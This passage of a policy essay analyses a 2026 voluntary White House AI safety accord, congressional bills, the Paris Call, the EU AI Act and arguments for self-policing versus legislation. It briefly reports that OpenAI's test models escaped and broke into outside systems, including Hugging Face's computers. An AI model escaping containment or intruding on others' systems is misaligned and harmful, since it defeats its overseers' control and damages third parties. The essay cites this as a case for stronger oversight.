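The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord contains no penalties, and its only statement on legislation is that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also said that about ten people would watch over the enterprise and that he would soon choose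 someone to oversee it.

The accord goes further than the companies' 2023 promises to the White House by including an auditor and a committee of directors. The committee could help directors act on safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The company's directors would have had a better chance of stepping in if they had heard directly from safety staff and an auditor.

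But the accord's summary of an auditor's job leaves open most of what makes an audit useful: who chooses and pays the auditor, what standard the controls must meet, and whether the public sees the results. The companies are not really set up to police each other either. They promised only to meet, whereas American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and see one another's grades. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, were not among the six signatories.

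The signatories read the accord differently from the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Presumably Amodei saw the last sentence, about legislation, as the point of the accord, while Sacks considered it close to a formality.

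### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

On the day of the accord, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. Other proposals were pending, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner cites as early attempts to govern the most capable models.

The most drastic response was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The libertarian magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. This is a serious problem with a ban based on traits, because a definition broad enough to cover precursors to superintelligence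 may also cover useful products. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is closer to what worried Amodei.

None of these bills had become law by early December, and the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, only recommended a single federal approach. Older laws on exports and procurement gave the government power over AI companies, but Congress did not write them with the safety of AI models in mind. The main American rules designed for frontier AI were therefore state laws, such as California's SB 53. Trump had signed an order in December 2025 to counter state regulation.

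Abroad, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk.

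The European Union has gone much further. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. They also apply to Meta, even though it refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply.

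| Measure | What it asks of frontier developers | What can happen to a company that does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Early government access to models | Nothing under the order itself, but officials can use export controls |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal check, an outside auditor and a board committee | No penalty |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared incident warnings | No penalty |
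| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, security and incident reports | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. The largest Californian fines would total less than $10 million, even for nine violations.

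### Self-policing or law?

Trump argued for self-policing mostly on grounds of speed. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution. He described AI as a race with China with no second place. The two governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he saw little reason to cooperate further while America was ahead. He also argued that companies would be careful because their own survival was at stake.

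Each of these points has some merit. Companies can change a safety practice in a week, while Congress may take years to amend a statute. Amodei has described how rules written too early can waste effort. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in what models can do (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

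The argument from speed works better against some laws than others. A requirement to get approval before every release could delay a company by weeks. A law that required only the accord's four layers would cost a company that had kept its word very little, because the company would already be paying for the auditor and the committee. The law would mainly slow down companies that had signed and then done nothing. The best remaining objection is that there is no agreement yet on what a good AI audit looks like, so a statute might require a poor one. Congress could address that by letting an agency update the standard.

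Competition with China is a better reason to keep delays short than to have no rules. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restricting American models could hand victories to Chinese rivals, and a long freeze might well do so. But the administration had imposed the restrictions it described without a new law. The public waited 12 days for GPT-5.6, and a delay that short is unlikely to decide a race between countries. Companies may find delays of unknown length harder to plan around, and a statute with deadlines could prevent them.

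Companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on others, which weakens Trump's appeal to self-interest as it weakened the chemical industry's early code. When OpenAI's test models escaped, they broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. A company that skips an audit to release a model sooner keeps the revenue, while others may bear much of the damage. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on technology and society, made this argument to the Associated Press and called for strong legal liability and regulation.

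If the law lets the government block a model, the government can use that power against a company it dislikes. This administration was fighting Anthropic in court when it ordered the June withdrawal, and the lack of a frontier AI statute did not protect Anthropic from that danger. Conner proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, but require public disclosure, let the company challenge the restriction in court and perhaps let Congress overrule it. A president could still abuse that power, but the company would at least know the reason for the restriction and be able to contest it.
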